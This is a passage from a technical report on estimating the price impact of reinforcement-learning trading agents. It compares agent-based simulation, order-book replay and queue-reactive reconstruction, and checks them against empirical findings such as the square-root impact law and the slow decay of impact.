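Momentum agents make the impact larger and change how it develops over time. Suppose they add half of the last minute's change in the gap, while the value agents still close 20 per cent of it. After the same 10-cent purchase, the gap goes to 13.0, 11.9 and 9.0 cents over the next three minutes, compared with 8.0, 6.4 and 5.1 cents without the momentum agents. The simulated impact of a purchase therefore increases with the number of momentum agents, and a developer who includes the wrong number will misestimate it.

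There is no agreed mix of trader types. Vyetrenko and colleagues used 100 value agents, 25 momentum agents, 5,000 noise agents and one market maker. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ten value agents, ten momentum agents, 100 noise agents and one liquidity provider. The strength of each group also depends on order sizes and arrival rates, which differ too, but a learning agent would probably meet quite different reactions in these two markets.

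A few traders can change the no-agent price. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) built a market of 50 value agents, 500 noise agents, 8 momentum agents and a market maker. They added five herding agents, which follow price trends using market orders. The simulations could then produce bubbles in which the price rose more than 2 per cent above the fundamental value. When the herding agents had to stop trading, the value agents brought the price back.

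This matters for a distortion penalty because the bubble can occur in the run without the learning agent. Zhu and colleagues found that learning agents with experience of bubbles traded against them and made them smaller and shorter. Their reward had no distortion penalty, but if it had, the agents would have been penalised for moving the price away from the no-agent price, even though they were moving it towards the fundamental value. Without the five herding agents, there would have been little or no bubble to suppress and no such penalty.

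Errors in the simulated population may also change the estimate suddenly. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) identifies three regimes in its simulated markets (collapsed, continuous and frozen) and reports that the response to the same trading strategy can differ markedly between them. A population that puts the market in the wrong regime could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of impact, even if most of its traders are realistic.

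The traders' memory also matters. In the formula above, any positive k makes the impact disappear eventually, but in the experiment by Balch and colleagues, the price settled at a new level. One of their explanations is that the zero-intelligence agents keep track of their holdings. An agent that has sold a share to the experimental agent owns one fewer than it otherwise would, so it values the next share more highly and makes higher bids and offers, possibly for the rest of the day.

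Memory can make price impact last longer or fade sooner, depending on what the traders remember. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) starts from a statistical model in which the chance of each order depends only on the current state of the book. After a metaorder, a large order executed in many small pieces, the price in that model stays at its peak. The study then adds a running total of recent buying and selling that fades over time and makes trades against the recent flow more likely. With this addition, the price falls partway back after the metaorder and settles there, as prices tend to do in real markets.

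### A simulated day and a real one

A paired run with a randomly generated fundamental value simulates a day that never happened. This is fine for training, because the agent needs many varied days and the penalty compares two simulated prices. But it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how the agent affected a particular share's price on a particular morning.

Researchers usually reply that historical prices can serve as the fundamental value. Byrd and colleagues gave each of 100 background agents noisy observations of the most recent historical trade, and the simulated price roughly followed the real price of IBM shares on 30 September 2008 and of Microsoft shares on 24 June 2016. The simulated price could still depart from the historical one. When an extra agent bought a large block of IBM shares at 10:00, the price rose higher than in the run without that purchase, even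 though the background agents' trades kept pushing it back towards the historical level.

Replacing a random series for the fundamental value with a historical one makes the simulated day more realistic, but not the traders' reaction. The fundamental value cancels out in the formula for d(t), so the replacement leaves the impact unchanged. In a full simulation it cancels only approximately, but the impact still depends mainly on how the traders respond.

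Following history closely also conflicts with measuring impact. If news raises the historical price by 50 cents, a simulated market with k = 0.05 covers 40 per cent of that rise in ten minutes, and one with k = 0.20 covers 89 per cent. The stronger pull reproduces the day better, but it also erases the agent's impact faster, because the traders respond to a gap opened by the agent just as they do to one opened by news. A close match to the historical price is therefore no evidence that the simulated impact is right, and a developer who tunes the simulation only for that match will tend to understate how long impact lasts.

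If the agent wasn't trading when the historical record was made, the record shows the no-agent price and is a reasonable guide for the background agents. If the agent was trading, the historical price already includes its impact, and the background agents will pull even the run without the agent towards that price. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) deals with a similar problem by subtracting the estimated cumulative impact of trades from historical prices before using them as a fundamental value. Its simulation then adds back the impact of each simulated trade, so trading can change what the asset is worth to others, which an ordinary fundamental value doesn't allow. But the impact must be estimated before the simulation runs, and any error in the estimate carries over into the no-agent price.

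minABIDES goes further and feeds the complete historical order stream into the exchange, with background agents trading alongside it. With no other traders, this is ordinary replay. Adding background agents makes part of the market responsive, but it also moves the price away from the record before the learning agent has done anything. The developer can no longer read the no-agent price from the data and has to run the market a second time with the background agents and without the learning agent.

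The recorded orders in minABIDES still arrive unchanged whatever the learning agent does, so the size of the reaction depends on how many background agents the developer adds. In Byrd's tests, these agents lost money on average against the historical orders, which he attributes to the sophisticated strategies of the banks and hedge funds behind those orders. Developers would most like to model how these firms react, but minABIDES only replays their orders.

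## The case for rebuilding the market from the record with a reaction model

Unlike minABIDES, reconstruction changes the recorded orders. It starts from what happened on a particular day and uses a model of traders' reactions, fitted to order data, to work out which of their orders the other traders would still have sent without the agent, and what others they would have sent.

As in replay, the record supplies the day's news and its mix of traders, and the model only has to supply the difference the agent made. With an agent-containing record, the estimated impact is

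P(a, r(a)) − P(0, r̂(0)),

where r̂(0) stands for the rebuilt orders of everyone else. Deletion replay starts from the same recorded price but leaves r(a) in the second term. If the agent sent no orders, there is nothing to rebuild and the estimate is exactly zero.

### Subtracting a fitted impact curve

The simplest version rebuilds only the price. An impact curve gives the average effect of a trade on the price at each time after the trade. To estimate the price without the agent, the developer adds up the remaining effects of the agent's trades and subtracts the total from the recorded price. If the agent did not trade in the record, the developer adds the total to estimate the price with the agent.

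*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three curves to build replays of this additive kind. Under the permanent curve, each trade that uses up the best price level shifts all later orders for good. Under the power-law curve, an initial move of one tick shrinks to 2/3 + (1/3)ℓ^(−1/2) of a tick after ℓ steps, so two-thirds of the move never goes away. Under the exponential curve, the remaining effect shrinks by the same fraction at every step. The table shows how much of a one-tick move remains under each curve, with the exponential effect set, for illustration, to halve every 100 steps.

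| Steps after the trade | Permanent | Power-law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Suppose a tick is 1 cent, the recorded price is 100.050, and the agent bought once 100 steps ago and again one step ago. Under the power-law curve, the agent's total impact is 1.70 cents, so the estimated price without the agent is 100.033. The estimate is 100.030 under the permanent curve and 100.035 under the exponential curve.

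The recorded price cancels out of the penalty because it appears in both P and P̂₀. The penalty is then λ times 1.70 cents, which depends only on the agent's own trades. It therefore has no noise and takes almost no compute, but it is also the same for a given purchase whether few or many shares are on offer.

A trade moves the price more when less volume is waiting at the best prices. Hafsi, Lillo and Szymanski (2026), in *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model*, sorted the 2025 trading days of E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on a US share index, into three groups by this waiting volume. A trade's immediate effect on the price was about 2.3 times as large in the group with the least volume as in the group with the most. A single average curve would therefore underestimate the agent's trading costs on days with little waiting volume and overestimate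 them on days with a lot.

A curve fitted to trades also assigns no effect to limit orders waiting in the book, so an agent could post and cancel them all day without being penalised.

### Mixing recorded or learned orders with traders who react

Another option is to combine recorded orders and programmed traders in one market, as minABIDES does. Karpe, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, did this in ABIDES with order data for five Nasdaq shares from early 2003. One agent replayed the recorded orders alongside six momentum agents, an agent that split a large order into equal pieces, and a learning agent that acted every 30 seconds.

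Adding the learning agent barely changed statistics such as the distribution of order volumes, so Karpe and colleagues concluded that their simulation is about as realistic as the recorded data. But recorded orders dominate those statistics, so they cannot show whether the simulated market reacts correctly to the agent. Almost all of the reaction comes from six traders who follow price trends. No trader sells more because the agent has pushed the price up, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much a purchase raises the price.

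Shi and Cartlidge (2023), in *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation*, replaced the recorded orders with a learned trader. Because order data are anonymous, they trained one neural network to imitate the orders of the whole market, then put it into ABIDES as a single background trader. It generates each order based on recent ones, and a setting determines whether these include the trading agent's orders. The background trader can react to the agent only when they are included; otherwise, its orders are generated without regard to the agent, much as in an insertion replay.

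Shi and Cartlidge used this setting to separate two parts of the price impact of an agent that traded a fixed share of market volume. As that share rose from 1 to 50 per cent, the impact with the setting off grew roughly in proportion, while the impact added by the reaction grew faster. At 1 per cent, the agent traded too little for the background trader to respond. This supports the argument that replay is adequate for small orders, at least in a market that reacts like this network. The results for large shares are less secure, since the network was trained on ordinary trading, which probably included few traders who accounted for half the volume.

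Reconstruction needs both a particular day's orders and a way for them to react, and each of these two simulators lacks one. Karpe and colleagues' simulator can only replay the day's orders unchanged, while Shi and Cartlidge's background trader reacts but produces a new day every time.

### Order rates that depend on the queue

Leclère and colleagues keep the recorded day and let its orders change. Their model treats each side of the order book as a queue with a total size q. Limit orders lengthen the queue, and cancellations and market orders shorten it. Limit orders arrive less often when the queue is long, and cancellations arrive more often. Models of this kind are called queue-reactive. In their simulations the rates per unit of time are

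- limit orders: 100 − 0.275q
- cancellations: 2 + 0.125q

The difference, 98 − 0.4q, falls as the queue grows, so an unusually long or short queue tends to return toward its usual length.

Market orders follow a Hawkes process, in which each order temporarily raises the rate at which further ones arrive. With the parameters in the simulations, a market order directly triggers 0.96 others on average. Those trigger more, so each order that arrives unprompted starts a cluster of about 25 orders on average, including itself.

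If the agent posts a limit order to sell, the queue of sell orders grows. Other traders then post fewer sell orders and cancel more of them than they otherwise would. The reconstruction has to undo this reaction.

### The randomness that a record hides

The rates alone do not determine which recorded orders to keep. For that, the markets with and without the agent need to share background randomness.

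Each type of order can be represented by a sheet of paper with time running along the bottom and dots scattered over it at random, one per unit of area on average. A line across the sheet shows the arrival rate, which rises and falls as the queue changes. Dots below the line are orders that arrive, and dots above it are orders that would have arrived if the rate had been high enough. The two markets have the same dots but different lines, so an order can arrive in one and not in the other.

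The record shows when the dots below the observed line occurred, but not how far below the line they were, and it shows none of the dots above. Many possible no-agent markets therefore fit the same record, and we can only find how likely each one is.

The paper's central theorem gives this distribution. Given the record, the height of each recorded order is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the arrival rate at that moment, independently of the others. The dots above the line are still scattered at random with the same density, and the record contains no information about them.

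This is harder to prove than it would be for a line fixed in advance, because the line depends on the dots. Each order that arrives changes the queue and therefore the later rates. The proof works because only dots below the line can move it. Leclère and colleagues give an example of how independence can fail otherwise. If someone picks out the second-highest dot on the sheet, the height of the highest dot gives information about it, since the second-highest must be lower, so the two groups of dots are no longer independent.

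The theorem holds for any arrival rates that depend only on past events, provided they stay finite and determine a unique path. It adds no approximation of its own, but if the fitted rates are wrong, the rebuilt market will be wrong too.

### Recovering the no-agent path step by step

Their algorithm for an agent-containing record tracks two queues, the observed one and the no-agent one, which start at the same size.

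1. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each recorded order that is not the agent's.
2. It computes the arrival rates at both queue sizes. For each type of order whose no-agent rate is higher than its observed rate, it draws a random waiting time for an extra order, using the difference between the rates.
3. It moves to whichever comes first: an extra order, the next recorded order or the agent's next order.
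4. An extra order joins the no-agent market. A recorded order stays in the no-agent market if U times its observed rate is no more than its no-agent rate. The agent's own order changes only the observed queue.
5. It updates both queues and returns to step 2 until the record ends.

Suppose the agent has posted sell orders, and at some moment the observed queue is 120 and the no-agent queue 100.

| Type of order | Rate at 120 | Rate at 100 | What happens to recorded orders | Extra orders |
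|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit orders | 67 | 72.5 | All stay | Arrive at rate 5.5 |
| Cancellations | 17 | 14.5 | Each stays with probability 14.5/17, about 0.85 | None |

If the next recorded event is a cancellation with U = 0.60, its height is 0.60 × 17 = 10.2, which is below 14.5, so the cancellation also happens in the no-agent market. With U = 0.95, the height would be 16.15, which is above 14.5, so the algorithm would leave the cancellation out.

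The extra limit orders add 5.5 units to the no-agent queue per unit of time, and the missing cancellations add another 2.5 on average. Together they close the gap of 20 at a rate of 8, or 40 per cent of the gap per unit of time. If the agent does nothing more, the average gap halves in about 1.7 units of time. Once the queues are equal, the rates are equal too, and the algorithm copies the record exactly until the agent sends another order.

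Deletion replay is the special case of this procedure in which arrival rates do not depend on the queue, so all recorded orders stay and no extra ones arrive. The procedure corrects for other traders' reactions only by letting arrival rates depend on the queue.

The algorithm tracks the total size of each queue rather than individual orders, so it never has to handle cancellations of orders that have already traded, as Farmer and Zamani did. However, this simplification means that a queue in the model can fall below zero.

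A similar algorithm inserts an agent into an agent-free record. If the recorded queue is 100 and the queue with the agent is 120, the algorithm keeps each recorded limit order with probability 67/72.5, about 0.92, and adds extra cancellations at rate 2.5. Leclère and colleagues point out that the two algorithms can be combined to compare strategies, by first removing the orders the agent sent and then inserting the orders another strategy would have sent, using the same randomness. This suits training better than swapping orders in a replay, because it also removes the reactions to the old orders.

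Each run of the algorithm gives one possible market without the agent, so a developer will usually want to run it many times and should average the prices before computing the penalty.

### From queues to prices

The algorithm produces orders and queue sizes, so the developer still needs a rule that turns them into prices. Leclère and colleagues take this rule from *Passive Market Impact* (Ouazzani Chahdi, Rosenbaum and Szymanski, 2024). Each market order to buy adds an amount κ(q) to the price, where q is the size of the queue of sell orders it meets, and κ(q) is smaller when the queue is larger. Market orders to sell subtract an amount in the same way. The price at any moment is the starting price plus the expected total of all these amounts, past and future.

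A sell order that waits in the queue therefore lowers the price without trading, because each later purchase raises the price by less than it would have. If κ(q) is a straight line with slope c, which is negative, the impact of the agent's limit orders has two parts:

- c times the sum of the gaps between the two queues at each purchase so far
- c times the present gap times the expected number of later purchases, each weighted by the share of the gap still open when it arrives

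For E-mini futures, Leclère and colleagues use a slope of −0.0000171 index points. If the gap is 20 units during 100 one-unit purchases, the first part is −0.034 points, about a seventh of a tick. When the agent sends market orders, the corresponding formula is generally intractable, so they use an approximation that drops part of the expected future.

Hafsi and colleagues tested this pricing rule on E-mini data from 2025. Buying and selling alone explained 42.2 per cent of the variance in price changes over 212-second intervals, measured on days not used for fitting. Including the size of the queue each trade met raised this to 43.7 per cent. The improvement is small, but the estimated slope was negative in every window of twenty trading days, as the rule requires. Their main results use a mid-price weighted by queue sizes, which depends on the queues by construction, but the slope had the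 same sign and a similar size with the ordinary mid-price.

The rule leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so a developer should not use it to calculate the no-agent price directly. It is safer to apply the rule to both queues, take the difference between the results as the impact, and subtract that impact from the recorded price. Price movements that the rule cannot explain are then in both the recorded and no-agent prices, and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

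### The application to E-mini futures

Leclère and colleagues applied their method to E-mini order data from 29 May 2025. Because the data are anonymous, they treated ten consecutive limit orders in the record as if one agent had sent them, and assumed that three of the ten traded and seven were cancelled within a randomly drawn time. They then waited for ten new limit orders and repeated the cycle, three times in all. The estimated impact grew as the chosen orders entered the queue and shrank as they were cancelled. It peaked at about a third of a tick.

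In this application, Leclère and colleagues built the no-agent queue by subtracting the marked quantities from the observed queue and leaving everyone else's orders unchanged, as deletion replay does. They did not use the reconstruction algorithm for this step. They used the reaction model only in the price formula, to estimate how much the remaining gap would matter in the future.

Subtraction and reconstruction give nearly the same queue just after the agent posts an order, but they diverge while the order waits. Hafsi and colleagues estimate that a gap in the E-mini queue closes at a rate of about 1 per second, which would halve it in 0.7 seconds. If the marked orders waited several seconds, the full algorithm would have closed most of the gap that subtraction left open. It might still have given a similar peak if the peak came soon after posting.

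The parameters of the price formula came from a separate fit by Hafsi, Lillo and Szymanski. Their published slope for all of 2025 is −0.0000081, about half as steep as the one used in the application, although they found steeper slopes in the spring. Impact is proportional to the slope, so using the annual slope would reduce the estimated impact from a third of a tick to about a sixth, with everything else unchanged.

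The application shows that the price formula can run on real order data and give an impact of plausible size. It cannot show whether that size is right, because the marked orders came from unknown traders and nobody knows what the price would have been without them.

### Reactions that the model leaves out

In the worked cases, other traders react to the agent only through the length of the queue it has joined or depleted. The queue on the opposite side does not change. Buyers might take a large sell order as bad news and lower their bids, but the reconstruction would keep every recorded bid as it was. Hafsi and colleagues found that the correlation between the numbers of market orders to buy and to sell was 0.76 at the same moment and 0.15 a minute apart, but the model treats the two as independent.

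The model assumes that background market orders do not respond to the agent, so it keeps every recorded market order when the agent posts limit orders. Hafsi and colleagues found that the rate of market orders visibly varies with the size of the queue, but they kept the assumption because it preserves the price formula. The reconstruction algorithm can handle market orders that depend on the queue, though calculating the price would then require a second set of simulations inside each rebuilt market.

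The assumption matters more when the agent sends market orders. In the Hawkes process, each background purchase makes further purchases more likely, but the agent's purchases do not. In daily fits to the E-mini data, a market order directly triggers 0.78 further orders on average, which implies about 3.5 once the orders triggered by those orders are included. If other traders responded to the agent in the same way, the reconstruction should remove about 3.5 background purchases for every purchase the agent made, but it removes none. The pricing rule partly compensates by raising the price immediately to account for expected further purchases.

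Removing all 3.5 purchases would probably remove too many. Purchases also cluster because of metaorders and shared news, and those clusters would remain if the agent did not trade. The same problem affects the queue-dependent rates. Traders may post fewer sell orders when the queue is long because the news that lengthened it also made them less willing to sell. If the agent lengthens the queue without any news, they may respond differently. Fitting a rate to anonymous orders does not separate reactions from common causes, and neither did Farmer and Zamani's measurements.

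The model of Leclère and colleagues also simplifies timing. Its response to a longer queue is a small change in arrival rates that lasts as long as the queue stays longer. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* reports that the gaps between real orders cluster around the time a message takes to reach the exchange and return, which suggests that several traders often race to respond to the same event. If a burst of cancellations came a fraction of a millisecond after the agent's order, the algorithm would treat them as ordinary cancellations and keep most of them.

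The pricing rule also leaves out direct changes to the best bid and ask, such as a new order between them or the cancellation of the last order at the best price. This is a minor problem for E-mini futures, where the best bid and ask were one tick apart for 97 per cent of trades, but it would be a serious one in a book with a wide gap, such as the example from Balch and colleagues.

Some of these gaps can be filled without a new theorem, because the existing one allows arrival rates to depend on the whole history of the market. A developer could make the rates depend on recent trades, the opposite queue or the time since the last order. Each addition requires more data to fit, and simple queue-reactive rates may be a poor starting point. In tests by Nigmatulin and colleagues, a simulator built on them showed almost no impact from a large order in AMD shares.

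A firm with its own agent can also collect better data than the public record offers. If the agent sends some small orders at random times, news cannot cause both those orders and what other traders do next. Any consistent change in other traders' orders is then a reaction to the agent, and the firm can fit the arrival rates to that reaction.

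## Does the price return after the agent trades?

After an agent buys and stops, the price might fall back to where it would have been without the purchase, fall only part of the way, or stay up. If the agent is penalized every minute for distorting the price, the penalties continue for as long as the effect lasts. In 2019, Balch and colleagues tested replay and agent-based simulation with a single large market order and found that the two methods can give opposite answers about whether the price returns.

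### One order in two artificial markets

The replay used an hour of real order data from the provider LOBSTER, containing 86,615 events. In 100 runs, an experimental agent made one purchase of twice the number of shares on offer at the best ask. The purchase came at 09:45:00 in the first run and five seconds later in each run after that. In another 100 runs, the agent sold shares instead. The program compared the mid-price in each run with the mid-price in a replay where the agent did nothing.

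The mid-price jumped and then moved back towards the baseline. After sales, it reached the baseline and stayed there. After purchases, it moved back more slowly and had not reached the baseline by the end of the 60 seconds plotted. Balch and colleagues also tried orders of 50, 200, 300 and 1,000 per cent of the best quote, with 20 purchases and 20 sales of each size. Larger orders moved the price further, and it took longer to return.

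Oddly, the smallest orders moved the mid-price slightly in the opposite direction to the trade. Buying half the shares at the best ask lowered it, and selling half the shares at the best bid raised it. These orders left shares at the best price, so they could not have moved the mid-price by themselves. The movement must have come from how the replay handled later orders, but Balch and colleagues do not explain it.

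The 100 purchases are also weaker evidence than 100 independent purchases would be. They all occurred within about eight minutes on one morning, and the 60-second windows overlap so much that most recorded orders appear in about a dozen of them.

Balch and colleagues used 100 zero-intelligence agents as the background traders in their simulated market, and the order took every share within 1 per cent of the best price. They treated each step of their 100 paired runs as a tenth of a second and followed the price for one minute after the order. The price settled at a new level and did not return to the baseline.

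### Why only one of the prices returned

In a replay, the price returns because the other traders sent their orders in a market where the agent did not trade. Suppose the agent buys every share at 100.02, which leaves the best ask at 100.03. A few seconds later, the record contains a new offer at 100.02, because that was still the price in the real market. The replay submits this offer unchanged, and the best ask returns to 100.02. As older orders trade or expire, recorded orders replace them, and the replayed book becomes nearly identical to the recorded one. The speed of the return depends on how often traders posted orders at the old prices that morning, which may be why it differed between purchases and sales.

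Balch and colleagues give three reasons why the simulated price did not return. The purchase removes offers from the book, so some later bids that would have traded at once have to wait. This effect is brief because each zero-intelligence agent cancels its old orders whenever it returns to the market. The purchase also changes the best ask, and so changes which agents choose to trade immediately.

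The remaining reason is that the background agents remember their holdings, which can matter for the whole run. Suppose each additional share is worth 20 cents less to its owner, as in Byrd's example, and the experimental agent buys 50 shares from 100 traders. On average, the traders now own half a share less and value the next share 10 cents more. The experimental agent never sells, so nothing reverses this. With 10,000 traders, the same purchase would raise the average valuation by only a tenth of a cent. The size of the lasting impact therefore depends partly on how many traders the researchers put in the market.

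The experiment can't show which method is right. The orders differed in size. In the example book from Balch and colleagues, an order for twice the shares at the best ask would be 400 shares, while an order for everything within 1 per cent would be at least 950. One market traded a real share and the other an invented asset with an arbitrary clock. Above all, nobody knows what a real market would have done with and without the same order. Balch and colleagues didn't choose between the methods, but noted that a lasting impact agrees better with existing models.

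### The square-root law

Measurements of real metaorders give a better idea of what to expect. Researchers usually record the price just before the first small order and just after the last, and count the change as positive if the price moved in the direction of the trade. On average, this peak impact roughly follows the square-root law:

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the whole market's daily trading volume, σ (sigma) is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement), and Y is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the impact in basis points (hundredths of a per cent) for a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent. For a share priced at $100, one basis point is one cent.

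| Metaorder as a share of daily volume | Impact with Y = 0.5 | Impact with Y = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 17 |
| 10% | 32 | 53 |

Price impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order a hundred times larger moves the price only ten times as far. Impact follows the same curve during a metaorder, so the first quarter of the shares causes half of the final impact.

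The value of 0.84 comes from the most complete study, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), in which Sato and Kanazawa used eight years of data covering every trading account and all liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They fitted the exponent on Q/V separately for each share, giving 2,299 estimates with a mean of 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly, so the small difference from one half probably comes from bias in the method.

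Other data give different values of Y. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud, 2025) found about 0.5 for Euro Stoxx index futures. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated 0.69 for Apple shares, then halved it to 0.34 because metaorders pieced together from anonymous data tend to include other people's trades.

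The square-root law does not hold everywhere. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, studied futures on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, where traders can either split an order themselves or have the exchange split it in public view. No single square-root curve fitted both kinds of order. A public order ten times as large moved the price only about twice as far, while the law predicts 3.2 times as far.

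The formula does not include the time a metaorder takes, and in most data its duration makes little difference to the peak. In Tokyo, the small orders that make up a metaorder typically arrive 25 to 150 seconds apart. If a replayed price recovers in each gap, the effects never add up. This is a serious problem for replay because an agent can learn that buying slowly avoids impact, when in the real market the price would keep rising as it bought.

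Replay misses part of even a single order's effect on the price. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) examines market orders in Tokyo for fewer shares than were available at the best quote. These orders did not move the mid-price at first. But by the time the market had traded the same number of shares again, the price had moved in the order's direction, roughly in proportion to the square root of the order's size. A replay would include only the part of this move that comes from the queue at the best quote running out sooner.

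Maitrier and colleagues call this impact "mechanical", meaning that it does not depend on any information behind the order. Their term includes other traders' responses, which are part of the reaction effect in this report. Some of the later price movement may also come from further orders by the same trader, or from other people acting on the same news.

### How much of the impact remains

Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, followed the price after about 8 million metaorders that institutional investors executed in US shares between 2007 and 2010. By the close of the same day, the impact had fallen to 66 per cent of its peak on average. The fall depended on how much the market had traded since the metaorder ended. If z is that volume divided by the volume traded while the metaorder was running, the fraction remaining is about

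(1 + z)^0.78 − z^0.78

The table applies this formula to a metaorder with a peak impact of 10 basis points.

| Volume since the end, relative to volume during execution (z) | Fraction remaining | Impact in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.7 |

Earlier studies often stopped following the price once it had fallen back to about two-thirds of its peak rise, partly because a well-known theory predicted that it would settle at the average price paid, so that neither the buyer nor the sellers would profit. If the price rises along a square-root curve, that average is two-thirds of the way from the starting price to the peak. Bucci and colleagues found that the price keeps falling past this level. Sato and Kanazawa also rejected the theory's prediction that the exponent in the impact law differs between shares depending on how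 traders split their orders.

The power-law curve that Nigmatulin and colleagues added to their replay also stops falling at two-thirds, but they themselves summarize the evidence as showing that real impact falls to about half after ten times the length of the execution.

The long-run level is much less certain. Bucci and colleagues estimate that about a third of the peak remains after roughly 50 days, and *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* (2026) adopts a similar figure for the permanent part. But another version of the curve fitted by Bucci and colleagues decays more slowly and eventually falls to zero.

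Noise makes this hard to measure. At a daily volatility of 2 per cent, a share typically moves by about 1,400 basis points over 50 days, while a third of a 10-basis-point impact is only about 3 basis points. Measuring that to within one basis point would take about 2 million independent metaorders. The 8 million in the data are not independent, since many involve the same shares on the same days.

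For training, the first few hours matter most. Suppose a metaorder takes half an hour and has a peak impact of 10 basis points, and the agent is penalized every minute for the next hour. If trading volume is steady, the formula gives an average impact of 7.4 basis points over that hour, or a total of 444 over the 60 minutes. The total would be 600 if the price stayed at its peak and at most 10 if it recovered within a minute. Within a trading day, the simulation's lasting impact is too high, but it is much closer to the measurements than a quick return would be.

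### A correct forecast looks like impact

These measurements come from investors, some of whom traded because they had good forecasts. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a share will rise by 20 basis points by noon. It buys 1 per cent of the daily volume, which adds another 10 basis points. The price rises by 30, so attributing the whole rise to the agent overstates its impact by a factor of three. If the agent's contribution later shrinks from 10 to 3, the price will still be up by 23, and most of the apparent impact will look permanent.

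Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues (2014), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, describe a simple model in which each trade's impact disappears immediately, but the trader acts on a forecast that comes true gradually. The average price movement after the trades grows and then levels off, which an observer could mistake for lasting impact. With one choice of parameters, it levels off at 1.5 times the immediate impact, and all of that comes from the forecast.

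They then examined 1.6 million metaorders from their own fund, along with the daily forecasts behind them. Before any correction, the price stayed for several days near the average price the fund had paid. To separate the causes, they fitted each day's price change jointly to the expected impact of that day's trades, the expected impact of earlier trades, and the fund's forecasts. With this correction, the estimated impact of a single metaorder fell to a small value, possibly zero, after about ten days.

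Most of the correction came from the fund's later trades. It often bought the same share for several days in a row, so each purchase kept the price up after the previous one. A developer would remove the effect of those later purchases in a stop-now comparison, where they would not have happened, but keep it in a whole-episode comparison, where they are part of what the agent did.

If the price stays up after the agent buys, it may still be no higher than it would have been without the agent. Suppose the agent buys at ten on news that becomes public at noon. The no-agent price also rises at noon, so the gap between the two prices can close even though the actual price never falls. A distortion penalty measures this gap, so the penalty should fade as the gap closes. A developer who instead waits for the price to return to its starting point will penalise the agent for being right. Paired runs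 and replays avoid this mistake because they compare the two prices at the same moment.

Traders also use recent prices to decide when to trade. On Hyperliquid, Barone and Lillo found that the price moved an average of 18 basis points in a public order's direction in the half hour before the order began. Before hidden metaorders, it moved an average of 7 basis points against the order's direction. The orders cannot have caused these movements, because they had not yet started.

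The lasting price movement was about 5 basis points smaller after public orders than after comparable hidden ones, and adjusting for the earlier movements reduced this difference by only 5 to 11 per cent. Other traders may react less when they can see that an order follows a fixed schedule. But traders choose which kind of order to use, so the difference may instead arise because those who choose public orders have less information.

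A good fit to the square-root law isn't enough to work out what the price would have been if one trader had stayed away, because a set of trades can follow the law without any one person having decided to make them. Maitrier and colleagues showed this by shuffling the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, which created metaorders that nobody had planned, and finding the same law. They conclude that all market orders affect the price in the same way, whatever the motive.

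Orders sent at random would be better evidence. Maitrier and colleagues mention such an experiment from 2010 and say it supports their view, but nobody has published the results.

Researchers also disagree about what explains the law. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives it mainly from the condition that price changes remain unpredictable, and suggests that impact becomes closer to proportional to trading speed when traders have strong short-term forecasts. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that the derivation assumes the average impact is about as large as the typical random price movement. The two can be very different, because a random walk can move far in either direction while its average movement is zero.

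### How small the agent has to be

A developer can ignore the market's reactions if the agent trades little enough, but the limit is lower than users of replay often assume. Maciejewski called the assumption of no reaction mild at 4.5 per cent of trading. Under the square-root law with Y = 0.5, however, a metaorder of 4.5 per cent of daily volume would move the price of a share with 2 per cent daily volatility by about 21 basis points.

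For an order of 0.01 per cent of daily volume, the square-root law gives an impact of 1 basis point, but the true figure may be lower. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) found that impact in US shares is roughly proportional to order size below about 0.1 per cent of daily volume. Scaling down in proportion from 3.2 basis points at 0.1 per cent gives about 0.3 basis points at 0.01 per cent. In the futures data of Maitrier and colleagues, however, the square-root law held for much smaller orders than this.

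Measurements for orders this small are hard to interpret. When several investors buy the same share on the same day, the price rise after a tiny purchase is mostly due to the others. According to *Co-impact* (2018), as an order gets smaller, its measured impact therefore approaches the impact of everyone else's trades rather than zero. The order's own effect could be well below the measured impact.

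The reaction could be large even if the total impact is only 1 basis point, because a large mechanical effect could offset it. This is less likely if each order is smaller than the quantity available at the best quote, because such an order doesn't move the mid-price at first. For the most liquid Tokyo shares, that quantity is also about 0.01 per cent of daily volume.

Ignoring reactions is therefore defensible for an agent that trades around 0.01 per cent of daily volume in one direction over a day, in orders smaller than the volume at the best quote. The error is probably no more than about one basis point. At 0.1 per cent, the total impact is around 3 basis points, and the developer should check whether the part due to reactions matters. At 1 per cent, ignoring reactions is hard to justify.

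The limit has to apply to the agent's total trading in one direction, not to each order separately. One hundred purchases of 0.01 per cent of daily volume add up to 1 per cent, and the law gives 10 basis points for the whole series. If the developer caps only order size, training can lead the agent to send more orders.

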